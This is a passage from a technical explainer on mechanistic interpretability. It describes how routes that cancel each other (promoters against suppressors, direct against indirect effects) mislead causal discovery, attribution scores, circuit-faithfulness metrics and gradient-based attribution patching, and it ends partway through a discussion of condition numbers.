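X is taking the pill, Z is pregnancy and Y is thrombosis, with Z = αX and Y = βZ − γX. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = (αβ − γ)X, which is zero whenever γ = αβ. If α is −0.5, β is 0.4 and γ is −0.2, the pill changes the risk of thrombosis by −0.2 through pregnancy and by +0.2 directly.

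The pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which carries its own risk of thrombosis. If these effects cancel, the pill doesn't change the overall rate of thrombosis. It still raises the risk for a woman who could not become pregnant anyway, because only the direct effect applies to her. Similarly, a model component whose effects through two routes cancel can look irrelevant until something alters one of them.

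Most algorithms that infer causes from data assume faithfulness, which means that if two variables are statistically independent, neither causes the other. Hesslow's example violates this assumption, and Marx and colleagues explain that the violation cannot be detected from the data. The data fit equally well with a graph in which the pill and thrombosis are separate causes of pregnancy. An algorithm could therefore delete the real link between the pill and thrombosis and reverse the one between pregnancy and thrombosis.

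An experiment can miss the effect too. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) points out that changing X alone leaves Y unchanged, because both routes respond and their effects cancel. Ablating one component of a model has the same weakness. The paper's remedy is to intervene on several variables at once. For example, if the experimenter holds pregnancy fixed and then varies the pill, the pill's direct effect appears.

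The corresponding experiment in a transformer is path patching, which changes what one component passes to one chosen later component but not what it passes elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens or cancels it.

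### Why near-cancellation is common

The contributions cancel exactly only if γ = αβ. For coefficients drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of this is zero, because the combinations that cancel form a surface in three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume. This is the usual defense of the faithfulness assumption.

The defense does not cover near-cancellation. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* that the sum of the two effects can be arbitrarily close to zero without being zero, so a finite dataset of any size may fail to distinguish near-cancellation from exact cancellation. Near-cancellation also doesn't require much of a coincidence. Suppose that α, β and γ are each equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The total effect then falls between −0.1 and 0.1 in about 10% of draws.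 In many of those draws both routes are weak, but in about 3% of all draws the direct effect is larger than 0.3 in magnitude and the other route cancels it to within 0.1.

Larger networks have more routes, so contributions can cancel in more ways. Mazaheri and colleagues compare the set of exact violations to a space-filling curve, which has no volume but passes close to every point.

All of this assumes random coefficients. But Mazaheri and colleagues argue that cancelling routes are "very likely" in engineered and evolved systems, because such systems contain controls that keep important quantities steady. In their example, gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B. When something suppresses A, B compensates, so C's activity stays the same.

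A trained network is closer to an evolved system than to a random draw. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce prediction error, which depends on the total at the output. It therefore does little directly to keep two offsetting routes small, and it can favor a new offsetting route when an existing one overshoots. Copy suppression by head 10.7 in GPT-2 small fits this description. None of these three papers on causal discovery studies language models, so the comparison is only an analogy. However, the erasing heads of GELU-4L show that training can produce routes that nearly cancel.

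Soares and colleagues propose replacing faithfulness with an assumption they call naturalness, that a strong causal effect should not come with only a weak association. They use past experiments on similar problems to estimate how strong an effect could be when the association is weak. In a language model, that upper limit would have to be very loose, because contributions many times larger than their net effect routinely cancel.

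### Two inputs that cancel before a ReLU

Attribution methods also assign credit to a model's inputs, such as the words of a prompt or the entries in a medical record. *CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical system that predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the predicted risk, but this effect may disappear if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. If a method gave both entries a score of zero, the model would appear to have ignored them.

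Their smallest example is a network that outputs 1 when two binary inputs are equal and 0 when they differ:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = 1 − h₁ − h₂

When both inputs are 1, each neuron receives 1 − 1 = 0 and outputs 0, so the answer of 1 comes entirely from the constant in the last line. Methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, give both inputs zero because neither neuron is active. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, here (0, 0), and also gives both inputs zero because they cancel at every point on that line. Yet changing either input to 0 would change the answer from 1 to 0.

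CAFE, the method that Dejl and colleagues propose, keeps positive and negative effects separate and estimates what each would have done without the other. At its most sensitive setting, it works through the example as follows:

1. At h₁, x₁ adds 1 and x₂ subtracts 1.
2. Without x₂, h₁ would have output 1. CAFE therefore credits x₁ with +1 there, and credits x₂ with −1 for bringing the neuron back to 0.
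3. At h₂ the roles are reversed, so x₂ gets +1 and x₁ gets −1.
4. The output subtracts both neurons, which flips the signs. Through h₁, x₁ gets −1, because it pushed toward the answer "different". Through h₂ it gets +1, because it kept that neuron off. The same holds for x₂ with the neurons exchanged.

Each input ends up with two scores, +1 and −1, and the constant gets +1, so the scores sum to the output of 1. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much of the cancelled effect to include. At 0.5, each input would get +0.5 and −0.5, and at 0 both inputs would score zero again.

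An earlier method, DeepLIFT, also treats the two signs separately. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, designed it to compare each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input and to divide the difference among the neuron's inputs. Its simpler rule, called Rescale, applies the same multiplier to positive and negative inputs. The other rule, RevealCancel, asks what the positive inputs add when they come first and what they add when they come after the negative ones, then takes the average:

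Δy⁺ = ½[f(x₀ + Δx⁺) − f(x₀)] + ½[f(x₀ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x₀ + Δx⁻)]

Here f is the neuron's activation function, x₀ is its input in the reference case, and Δx⁺ and Δx⁻ are the positive and negative changes from it. A matching formula gives Δy⁻, the share of the negative inputs.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the difference between Rescale and RevealCancel with a network that finds the smaller of two numbers by computing i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). With inputs of 5 and 3 and a reference of zeros, the ReLU outputs 2, which Rescale attributes as +5 to the first input and −3 to the second. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from the first input, so the second input gets 3 and the first gets 5 − 5 = 0, even though setting the first input to 0 would change the network's output from 3 to 0. RevealCancel assigns ½ · 5 + ½ · 2 = 3.5 to the positive side and −1.5 to the negative side. The first input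 then gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and the second also gets 1.5.

However, RevealCancel also returns zeros on the network for equal inputs. It finds the conflict inside each neuron, giving x₁ +½ at h₁ and −½ at h₂, but then combines each input's effects into one signed score, so the two halves cancel at the output. CAFE avoids this by keeping separate positive and negative totals throughout the network.

How much CAFE helps depends on how much cancellation the data contain. Dejl and colleagues built datasets with known correct scores, in which every ordinary feature had a switch that could cancel it. In the version with two features and ReLU neurons, the typical error was 3.18 for integrated gradients, 1.59 for the best competing method and 0.35 for CAFE at full sensitivity. They could not include RevealCancel because the available software was incompatible with theirs. On five real datasets, the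 differences were much smaller. Moderate sensitivity settings usually did best, but on one dataset another method was slightly ahead.

Counting effects that did not happen also adds noise. Shrikumar and colleagues saw this in a network trained to find patterns in DNA. RevealCancel identified the importance of one pattern that gradient methods sometimes missed, but its results were less noisy when they used it only in the later, fully connected layer. In the earlier layers, an input too weak to activate a neuron may be meaningless.

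An attribution method can also exaggerate cancellation. In an example from Dejl and colleagues, the output of a small network with a smooth activation function rises by about 0.11 between a reference input and the input of interest. Integrated gradients gives the two features −5.66 and +5.77, a gross-to-net ratio of about 100, even though the second feature could not have raised the output by more than 0.16. CAFE gives −0.05 and +0.16, a ratio of about 2, when it ignores cancelled effects, but the ratio rises to about 900 when it counts them in full.

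In some methods, the analyst chooses the gross-to-net ratio. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule that gives the positive terms α times the total effect and the negative terms β times, where α − β = 1. Setting α to 2 and β to 1 produces a ratio of 3 at every step, whatever the network does. A gross-to-net ratio for inputs therefore depends as much on the method as on the network. Direct logit attribution has less of this problem because, once the normalization is fixed, the last step of a transformer is a plain sum.

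### Circuits that leave out the suppressors

Researchers who study a particular behavior often look for a circuit, a subset of components or connections that explains it. To test a circuit, they replace the output of everything outside it, usually with values from another prompt, and measure how much of the behavior remains. The resulting score is also called faithfulness, although it has nothing to do with the assumption about causal links. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, define it as

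f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is the margin, "full" is the intact model and "empty" is the model with every component replaced. A score of 1, or 100%, means that the circuit has the same margin as the whole model.

Suppose that a behavior has four promoters worth +2 each and two suppressors worth −2 each, and that the empty model's margin is zero. If each contribution stays fixed, four possible circuits score as follows:

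| Circuit | Margin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two promoters | 4 | 100% |
| All four promoters | 8 | 200% |
| Two promoters, both suppressors | 0 | 0% |
| All six components | 4 | 100% |

The first circuit gets a perfect score with half the promoters and none of the suppressors. If an analyst then discovers the suppressors and adds them, the score drops to zero, even though the circuit now contains more of the real mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this case.

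A score above 100% at least shows that something is missing. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which looks for circuits behind refusal and sycophancy, reports such scores as overshoot without capping them at 100%. It counts a circuit as faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between two versions of a run. The two-promoter circuit in the table would pass that test with no sign of a problem.

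Automatic searches can systematically leave out suppressors. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works backward from the output and tries removing each connection. It discards the connection if the removal worsens a chosen measure by less than a threshold. When the measure is the margin, removing a suppressor improves it, so ACDC always discards the suppressor. On GPT-2 small's naming task, searches that used the margin failed to recover the negative name movers.

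Conmy and colleagues found that a natural fix, matching the model's margin instead of maximizing the circuit's, was unstable. During one run of an early version of ACDC, the circuit's margin ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the known circuit's margin was 3.55. Whenever the margin was above the target, the algorithm removed promoters that it would have kept if the margin had been below the target. The result therefore depended on the order in which the algorithm tested the connections.

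### Comparing whole output distributions

Conmy and colleagues prefer to compare the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to every token. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, q(t) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it penalizes overshooting. Suppose "Rome" and "Paris" are the only two tokens in the earlier example, where the contributions are +6, +4, −5 and −4. The model's margin of 1 gives "Rome" a probability of 73%. A circuit that contains only the +6 promoter gives it 99.8%. Its faithfulness is 600%, but its divergence of 1.03 (with natural logarithms) shows a poor match.

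ACDC did better on the naming task with KL divergence than with the margin. Conmy and colleagues measured how well it recovered the connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the margin. Even so, it found the negative name movers only at very small thresholds, which also include many other connections. The comparison is also imperfect because the circuit found by hand may contain mistakes.

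KL divergence has its own drawbacks. It penalizes any mismatch, even one unrelated to the behavior, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that it tracks a lot of variation that a researcher may not care about. For example, a head that favors city names in general changes the distribution but not the margin of "Rome" over "Paris", so the search may include it. KL divergence also doesn't depend on which answer is right. In the two-token example, a circuit with a margin of −1 answers "Paris", yet its divergence is only 0.46, less than half that of the circuit that answers "Rome" too confidently.

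A divergence of zero also doesn't rule out omissions that cancel exactly. A circuit with only the +6 promoter and the −5 suppressor has the right margin and zero divergence, even though it lacks the other two components. This is much less likely to happen by chance with a full vocabulary and many prompts, because the missing components would have to offset each other for every token on every prompt.

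Mueller and colleagues take another approach and use two scores for two purposes. Both evaluate circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Cₖ is the circuit that contains a share k of the connections. The integrated circuit performance ratio is higher, and therefore better, for methods that find promoters. The integrated circuit-model distance measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the model's in either direction, so zero is best. This distance is meant for researchers who want the whole mechanism, including the parts that work against the answer.

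A method can still get a worse second score because it finds suppressors. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that a method which ranks components by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, puts strong suppressors into its small circuits. Those circuits contain few promoters to outweigh the suppressors, so their faithfulness falls well below 1 and the distance goes up, even though the ranking may be accurate.

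Another check is to remove the circuit and see what the rest of the model does. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls this measure kill. It equals 1 when removing the circuit has the same effect as removing every candidate component. If the circuit consists of the +6 and +4 promoters, removing it leaves a margin of −9, a drop of 10, while removing every component causes a drop of only 1. The paper caps the effect at 1 so that the extra drop doesn't raise the circuit's score. This keeps a circuit from scoring higher by leaving out suppressors, but it also hides evidence that they are missing.

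The choice of measure changes which components researchers find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that different combinations of measure and corruption method (the way researchers produce the replacement values) recover different sets of heads on the naming task, and that none recovers the whole known circuit.

Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes what the components inside it receive. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) calls this context distortion and finds pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the more faithful one does worse on a separate test of behavior. Coupled suppressors are an obvious source of this distortion. If a circuit keeps head 10.7 but leaves out some of the heads that copy "Mary", the test measures a smaller opposing contribution than the head makes in the intact model, and comparing outputs cannot recover the difference.

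## How cancelling paths mislead gradient estimates of a part's effect

Activation patching captures the later layers' response, which direct logit attribution ignores, but it needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. Its estimates are good for most components, but they can be far too low for a component whose effects reach the output along opposing paths.

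### Attribution patching as a straight-line estimate

Let M(a) be the margin as a function of one component's output a, with the later layers free to respond. Patching replaces a with a + δ, where δ is the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts. The true effect is

T = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A first-order Taylor expansion treats M as a straight line near a:

M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + g · δ

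Here g is the gradient of M at a, which gives the rate at which the margin changes with each entry of a. Subtracting M(a) leaves the attribution-patching estimate:

A = g · δ

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives g for every component in one backward pass. The method also needs one forward pass on each of the two prompts, so it takes three passes in total, regardless of the number of components. Neel Nanda proposed the method in 2022.

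The estimate is exact if the margin changes linearly between a and a + δ. Attention weights, activation functions and normalization all make the change nonlinear, and Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which this nonlinearity hides important components.

Saturated attention can make gradient estimates misleading. Suppose a patch moves a token's attention score from 10 above its only competitor to 10 below it. The attention weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.0009 because the weight barely changes with the score near the starting point. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

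The other situation is cancellation between paths, which requires a different fix.

### Direct and indirect effects

A component's output affects the margin directly, because it stays in the residual stream until the top. It also affects the margin indirectly, because later layers read it and change what they write. Suppose a later layer's output changes by s for each unit of change in its input. A change of δ in the stream then becomes δ(1 + s) after that layer. With two such layers it becomes

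δ(1 + s₁)(1 + s₂) = δ(1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂)

The 1 is the direct path, s₁ and s₂ are the paths through one layer, and s₁s₂ is the path through both. In a real model these numbers are matrices, but the gradient splits in the same way, into 2ⁿ paths for n later layers.

The effect can be negative along some of these paths and positive along others, as with birth control pills and thrombosis. Coupled suppression, such as the erasure of head 2's output in GELU-4L, produces this pattern.

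Now suppose that patching a component raises the margin by 10 along the direct path and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so the true effect is 1. The direct path is close to linear, so the gradient estimates it well. The indirect paths run through attention and activation functions, where the gradient is less accurate. The total is very sensitive to errors there:

| Error in the indirect part | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated total |
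|---|---|---|
| 10% too small | −8.1 | 1.9 |
| None | −9 | 1 |
| 10% too large | −9.9 | 0.1 |
| 20% too large | −10.8 | −0.8 |

If a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, its total effect is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.1, which is ten times too small. In general, the relative error in the total is the relative error in the indirect effect multiplied by the ratio of the indirect effect's size to the total, which is 9 here. A component with a direct effect of 1 and no indirect effect is just as important, but its estimate doesn't amplify errors in this way.

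The table shows that the total can also be too high. Kramár and colleagues worry less about that because they use attribution patching as a filter. They rank all components by estimated effect and then apply activation patching to the top ones, which exposes any overestimates. A component with an estimate of 0.1 may rank thousands of places down the list, too low to be checked.

### How GradDrop separates the paths

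Kramár and colleagues' remedy for cancellation is GradDrop, which they combine with the attention fix in a method called AtP\*. For a model with L layers, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts, as in ordinary attribution patching.
2. Choose one layer and set the gradient through its output to zero during the backward pass. This has the same effect on the estimate as holding that layer's output fixed, so every path through the layer disappears.
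3. Multiply the resulting gradients by δ to get a new estimate for each component.
4. Repeat for every layer, which gives L estimates per component.
5. Take the absolute values of the estimates, average them and multiply by L/(L − 1).

The rescaling is necessary because one of the L estimates is always zero. Dropping the component's own layer removes all of its paths, including the direct one. Written as a formula, the final score is

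C = (|A₁| + |A₂| + … + |A_L|)/(L − 1)

where each A is the estimate with one layer dropped.

In a 12-layer model, suppose the whole indirect effect in the example runs through a single layer, and the gradient estimates it at −9.9. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 10, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.1. These add up to 11, which is divided by 11 to give a score of 1. The score is also 1 if nine layers each carry −1.1, because dropping any one of them gives 1.2. The score matches the true effect only by coincidence, since a 24-layer model would give 0.53 in the single-layer case. Scores of 1 and 0.53 are both far above 0.1, which may be enough to move the component into the part of the list the analyst checks.

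GradDrop detects opposing paths even when the original estimate was correct. If the direct effect were +10 and the true indirect effect −10, the correct total would be 0, but the 12-layer score would be 0.91. Activation patching would show that the component has no effect by itself. GradDrop also discards the sign, so its score can help decide what to test but doesn't estimate the effect.

The method adds L backward passes and no forward passes. Reusing intermediate results reduces the number to (L + 1)/2. For some searches this initial computation isn't worthwhile, because ordinary attribution patching already finds the important components.

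### Did cancellation cause the errors?

To find out, Kramár and colleagues examined neurons in Pythia-12B on one pair of prompts, in which the model names the country that Barcelona or Beijing is in. They divided the size of each neuron's true direct effect by the size of its true total effect. This ratio is 10 in the example above. Three of the most badly underestimated neurons that GradDrop recovered had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median among all neurons with a direct effect was 0.77.

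The two high ratios fit the explanation well. A ratio of 12.2 means the indirect effects oppose the direct one and are at least 11.2 times as large as the total, so a 10% error in them would be larger than the total. For the neuron with a ratio of 5.35, the same percentage error would change the total by at least 44%.

The neuron with a ratio of 0 doesn't fit the cancellation explanation because, like any neuron at an earlier token position, it has no direct effect for its indirect effects to cancel. Its indirect effects could still cancel each other, for example +10 through one later layer and −9 through another. GradDrop would separate those too, because it removes layers one at a time. But a direct-effect ratio can't test this, so it remains a guess without measurements of the individual paths. The direct evidence for cancellation is therefore two neurons on one pair of prompts, along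 with the general result that GradDrop finds components that the plain gradient misses.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, approach the problem from the other end. They leave the paths together and improve the estimate of their sum by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion:

T = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M, which describes how the gradient changes as the component's output changes.

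In the running example, let x go from 0 (no patch) to 1 (full patch), and suppose the direct part is 10x and the indirect part is −9.9x + 0.9x². At x = 1 these equal 10 and −9, so the true effect is 1. At x = 0 their slopes are 10 and −9.9, so the first-order estimate is 0.1. The second derivative is 1.8, and the second-order correction is half of that, 0.9, which brings the estimate to 1. The corrected estimate is exact only because the example has no higher-order terms.

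For a component with a thousand entries, H has a million, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. Zhang and Wang compute Hδ by taking the dot product of the gradient g with δ and differentiating the result. They then take the dot product of Hδ with δ and halve it to get the correction. On Pythia-410M, this took about 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

A single correction can overshoot if the curvature changes along the way. The multi-step version divides δ into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and the Hessian term at the start of each:

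A_K = Σ [gₖ · (δ/K) + ½ (δ/K)ᵀHₖ(δ/K)]

Using K steps divides the upper limit on the remaining error by K², so five steps make it 25 times smaller but require ten backward passes instead of two.

Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks include the naming task and completing factual statements:

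| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, naming | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, naming | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction helped a great deal on the naming task in GPT-2 and Llama, but in Pythia-410M a single correction doubled the error because the patch was too large for a quadratic approximation. On factual statements, most of the error remained even with five steps. The correction worked better for typical heads than for these top five. Across four models, it reduced the median relative error by 72% to 90%. For neurons, the reduction was 56% to 67% when the patch came before the activation function, but only 2% to 7% when it came after, where plain attribution patching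 was already accurate.

### Why a component's own curvature is not enough

A correction that takes less compute uses only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that this made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. In three models, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times this local curvature, and the correlation between the two was 0.04.

In the example, the component's direct effect is the straight line 10x, so all the curvature comes from the later layers' response. A formula that ignores those layers would therefore give a correction of zero.

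The GradDrop part of AtP\* changes the gradient through whole layers, so it doesn't fit Zhang and Wang's description of AtP\* as a method that relies on local curvature. They also tested their own version of GradDrop, which they describe as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region changes", whereas the original drops the gradient through one layer at a time. In their comparison on Pythia-410M, the second-order correction reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.4% to 1.0%, and their version of AtP\* reduced it to 2.9%. Because they didn't test the original GradDrop, this comparison is weak evidence about which method handles cancelling paths better.

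They also did not separate direct from indirect effects, so it is unclear how many of the errors they corrected came from cancellation. The correction helped with head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, an early member of the naming circuit that has the seventh-largest true effect of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th. This head passes information to later heads, so its effect is probably almost all indirect. If its paths cancel, they resemble those of the neuron with a ratio of 0.

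### The reliability score when the estimate is near zero

Zhang and Wang also propose a score for deciding which estimates to trust. It divides the size of the second-order correction by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |A|

A score well below 1 means curvature hardly matters, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the running example, R is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the error may be much larger than the estimate.

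Cancellation drives R's denominator, the first-order estimate, toward zero. If the indirect part started with a slope of −10 instead of −9.9, the estimate would be exactly 0 and R would be undefined. Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite in that case, so the component gets a correction. For estimates near zero, they recommend looking at limits on the absolute error instead.

A trivial component can also score as high as an important one. A component with an estimate of 0.0001 and a correction of 0.0009 has the same score of 9 as the one in the example, although its effect is a thousand times smaller. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. When Zhang and Wang grouped components by the size of their true effects, the score was highly accurate in all but the quarter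 with the smallest effects. The score may therefore work well for components that seem unimportant only because their paths cancel, since their true effects can be large.

A large R warns of a bad estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the correction will be good. In the earlier example of saturated attention, where the attention weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0, R is about 10. But the curvature at the starting point is also tiny, so a single correction raises the predicted drop only from 0.0009 to 0.01. Recomputing the attention weight solves the problem.

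Calculating the score R for a component also saves little work, because its numerator is the correction itself, and anyone who has it can already correct the estimate. The score is more useful for deciding where to take several steps or run activation patching.

### Averaging over prompts

Effects can also cancel between prompts. Suppose patching a head raises the margin by 4 on half the prompts and lowers it by 4 on the other half. The average effect is 0, but the average absolute effect is 4. The Sudoku heads that suppress a digit on one puzzle and promote it on the next would produce results like this.

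Kramár and colleagues measure this kind of cancellation with the ratio

1 − |Σ Tₚ| / Σ |Tₚ|

where Tₚ is the component's true effect on prompt p. It is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. It equals 1 minus the inverse of the gross-to-net ratio, with prompts taking the place of components. They found frequent cancellation across 120 pairs of naming prompts, so they take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging.

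The signed average shows whether a component tends to favor one answer across the task. The average of absolute values shows whether it matters on individual prompts, but it also counts noise as an effect. For example, estimates that vary randomly between −1 and +1 average about 0, but their absolute values average about 0.5. Kramár and colleagues use both. They take absolute values before averaging their estimates, but compare the results with true effects that are signed averages. A head that alternates between +4 and −4 would therefore rank high in their estimates but appear unimportant when measured by its true effect.

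Averaging over many prompts can also correct some errors that come from cancelling paths. Two paths tend to cancel more closely on some prompts than on others, so a component with an estimate of 0.1 on one prompt may have a much larger one on the next. Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helped less over many prompts for this reason. They recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, they recommend the attention fix without GradDrop, or plain attribution patching for neurons.

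However, averaging over prompts does not remove every error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's estimate tends to be wrong in the same direction throughout a task. They measured some components' effects exactly on a set of calibration prompts and used the typical error to correct the average estimates on new prompts. On factual statements, this cut the error by 75% to 79% in two models. On the naming task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because the exact measurements came mainly from prompts where the component's estimate was large.

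### Do relevance-based rules help?

Other methods replace the gradient altogether. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) multiplies δ by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for the output backward through the network by fixed rules. RelP treats the scaling factor in normalization and the attention weights as constants. For an activation function, it replaces the slope at one point with the ratio of output to input, which is less sensitive to local curvature. RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

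Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching, which measures the true effects, on 100 pairs of naming prompts. For the feedforward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better in seven other models, although the improvement was smaller for attention layers.

More accurate estimates of each path should make the estimate of a cancelling total more accurate. In the running example, reducing the error in the indirect part from 10% to 1% changes the estimated total from 0.1 to 0.91. But RelP still adds positive and negative paths together, so any remaining error is still magnified ninefold. One of its optional rules gives positive contributions more weight than negative ones, which would shift the balance between the paths.

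Another problem is that holding attention weights constant removes every path that works by changing where a later head attends. For example, when a patch weakens a head that promotes "Mary" in GPT-2 small, RelP leaves out the matching drop in suppression by head 10.7, so it probably overestimates how much the promoting head matters. The erasing heads in GELU-4L, however, copy and reverse what they read, and RelP can capture that path with attention fixed. A correlation over all components doesn't show how well RelP handles either case.

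The choice of rule greatly affects the result. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared RelP with a method based on integrated gradients. Across five models and six tasks, the average rank correlation between their scores was only 0.36. Just 23% of the heads and feedforward layers that either method put in its circuit for a task appeared in both circuits. The comparison doesn't show which method is closer to the truth.

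Even a high benchmark score may not mean that a method has found the suppressors. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking of components directly, so that the top of the list preserves the behavior wherever the analyst cuts it. The method leads the MIB benchmark with an integrated circuit performance ratio of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its circuits' margins are therefore several times the full model's on average, which may partly reflect missing suppressors.

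### What to check in practice

Gradient estimates work best for neurons and individual heads, because patching one of them changes the model only slightly. Patching a whole layer makes a larger change, but there are few enough layers that running activation patching on each one is usually practical.

It is better to apply activation patching to a sample of the lower-ranked components as well as to those with the highest estimates. Checking only the top can't reveal components that the estimates wrongly ranked low, and it gives a poor measure of the typical error. Zhang and colleagues tried correcting the untested estimates by the median error of the top components, which made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Basing the correction on a sample spread evenly over large and small estimates reduced the error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, with the same running time as checking more of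 the top. But this method applies the same correction to every untested component, so it can't identify one whose paths cancel.

Comparing each estimate with the direct effect is a way to look for such components that takes little compute. If the direct effect is 10 and the estimated total is 0.1, there is good reason to run activation patching. This check misses components that act only through later layers, so GradDrop is worth the extra compute on a single pair of prompts. If the analyst uses the second-order correction instead, they should increase the number of steps until the estimate stops changing. The size of the correction is a better guide to what needs testing than its ratio to the estimate. Over many prompts, a large gap between the signed average and the average of absolute values means the component's effect changes sign from prompt to prompt.

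Researchers can also put an upper limit on the effects that the list has missed. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the lower-ranked components and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with that of the subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect among the lower-ranked components. The test assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, which is untrue of a promoter and a suppressor that responds to it. But such a pair seldom ends up in the same subset, because each subset contains only 1% or 3% of the components.

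## When a cancelling sum is fragile and when it is stable

Two margins with the same gross-to-net ratio can respond very differently to the same kind of damage. Arithmetic explains much of the difference and gives predictions that experiments can test, though it is not evidence about any particular model. The example is again a margin with promoters worth +10 and suppressors worth −9, for a ratio of 19.

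### The worst case

Suppose each contribution kᵢ changes by a fraction εᵢ of its size, and no fraction is larger than e. The change in the net is then

ΔN = Σ εᵢkᵢ, so |ΔN| ≤ e · Σ|kᵢ| = eG

Dividing by the net gives the relative change:

|ΔN|/|N| ≤ e · G/|N|

Errors of 5% can therefore change the net in the example by up to 5% × 19 = 95%. The net falls by 95% if every promoter shrinks by 5% and every suppressor grows by 5%, which leaves 9.5 − 9.45 = 0.05. If every contribution had the same sign, errors of 5% could change the net by at most 5%.

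Numerical analysts, who study the errors computers make in arithmetic, call G/|N| the condition number of a sum. Johnson (2019) derives it in *Notes on the accuracy of naive summation* for a computer that rounds after every addition, so his limit on the error also grows with the number of terms. *QRecoupling.jl* (2026), which describes software for heavily cancelling sums in quantum physics, gives the simpler rule for errors in the terms alone.

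The condition number also determines the smallest change that could make the outcome a tie. Setting eG equal to |N| gives e = |N|/G, the inverse of the ratio. This is 5.3% in the example, about 7% at the median ratio Oskin measured, and 2.4% at the baseline model's ratio of 41. Higham (2020) points out in *What Is a Condition Number?* that when the condition number is large, small changes can but need not have large effects.

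### Random errors in few or many contributions

The worst case requires every error to match the sign of its contribution. Suppose instead that the errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of s. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of the change in the net is

SD(ΔN) = s · √(Σ kᵢ²)

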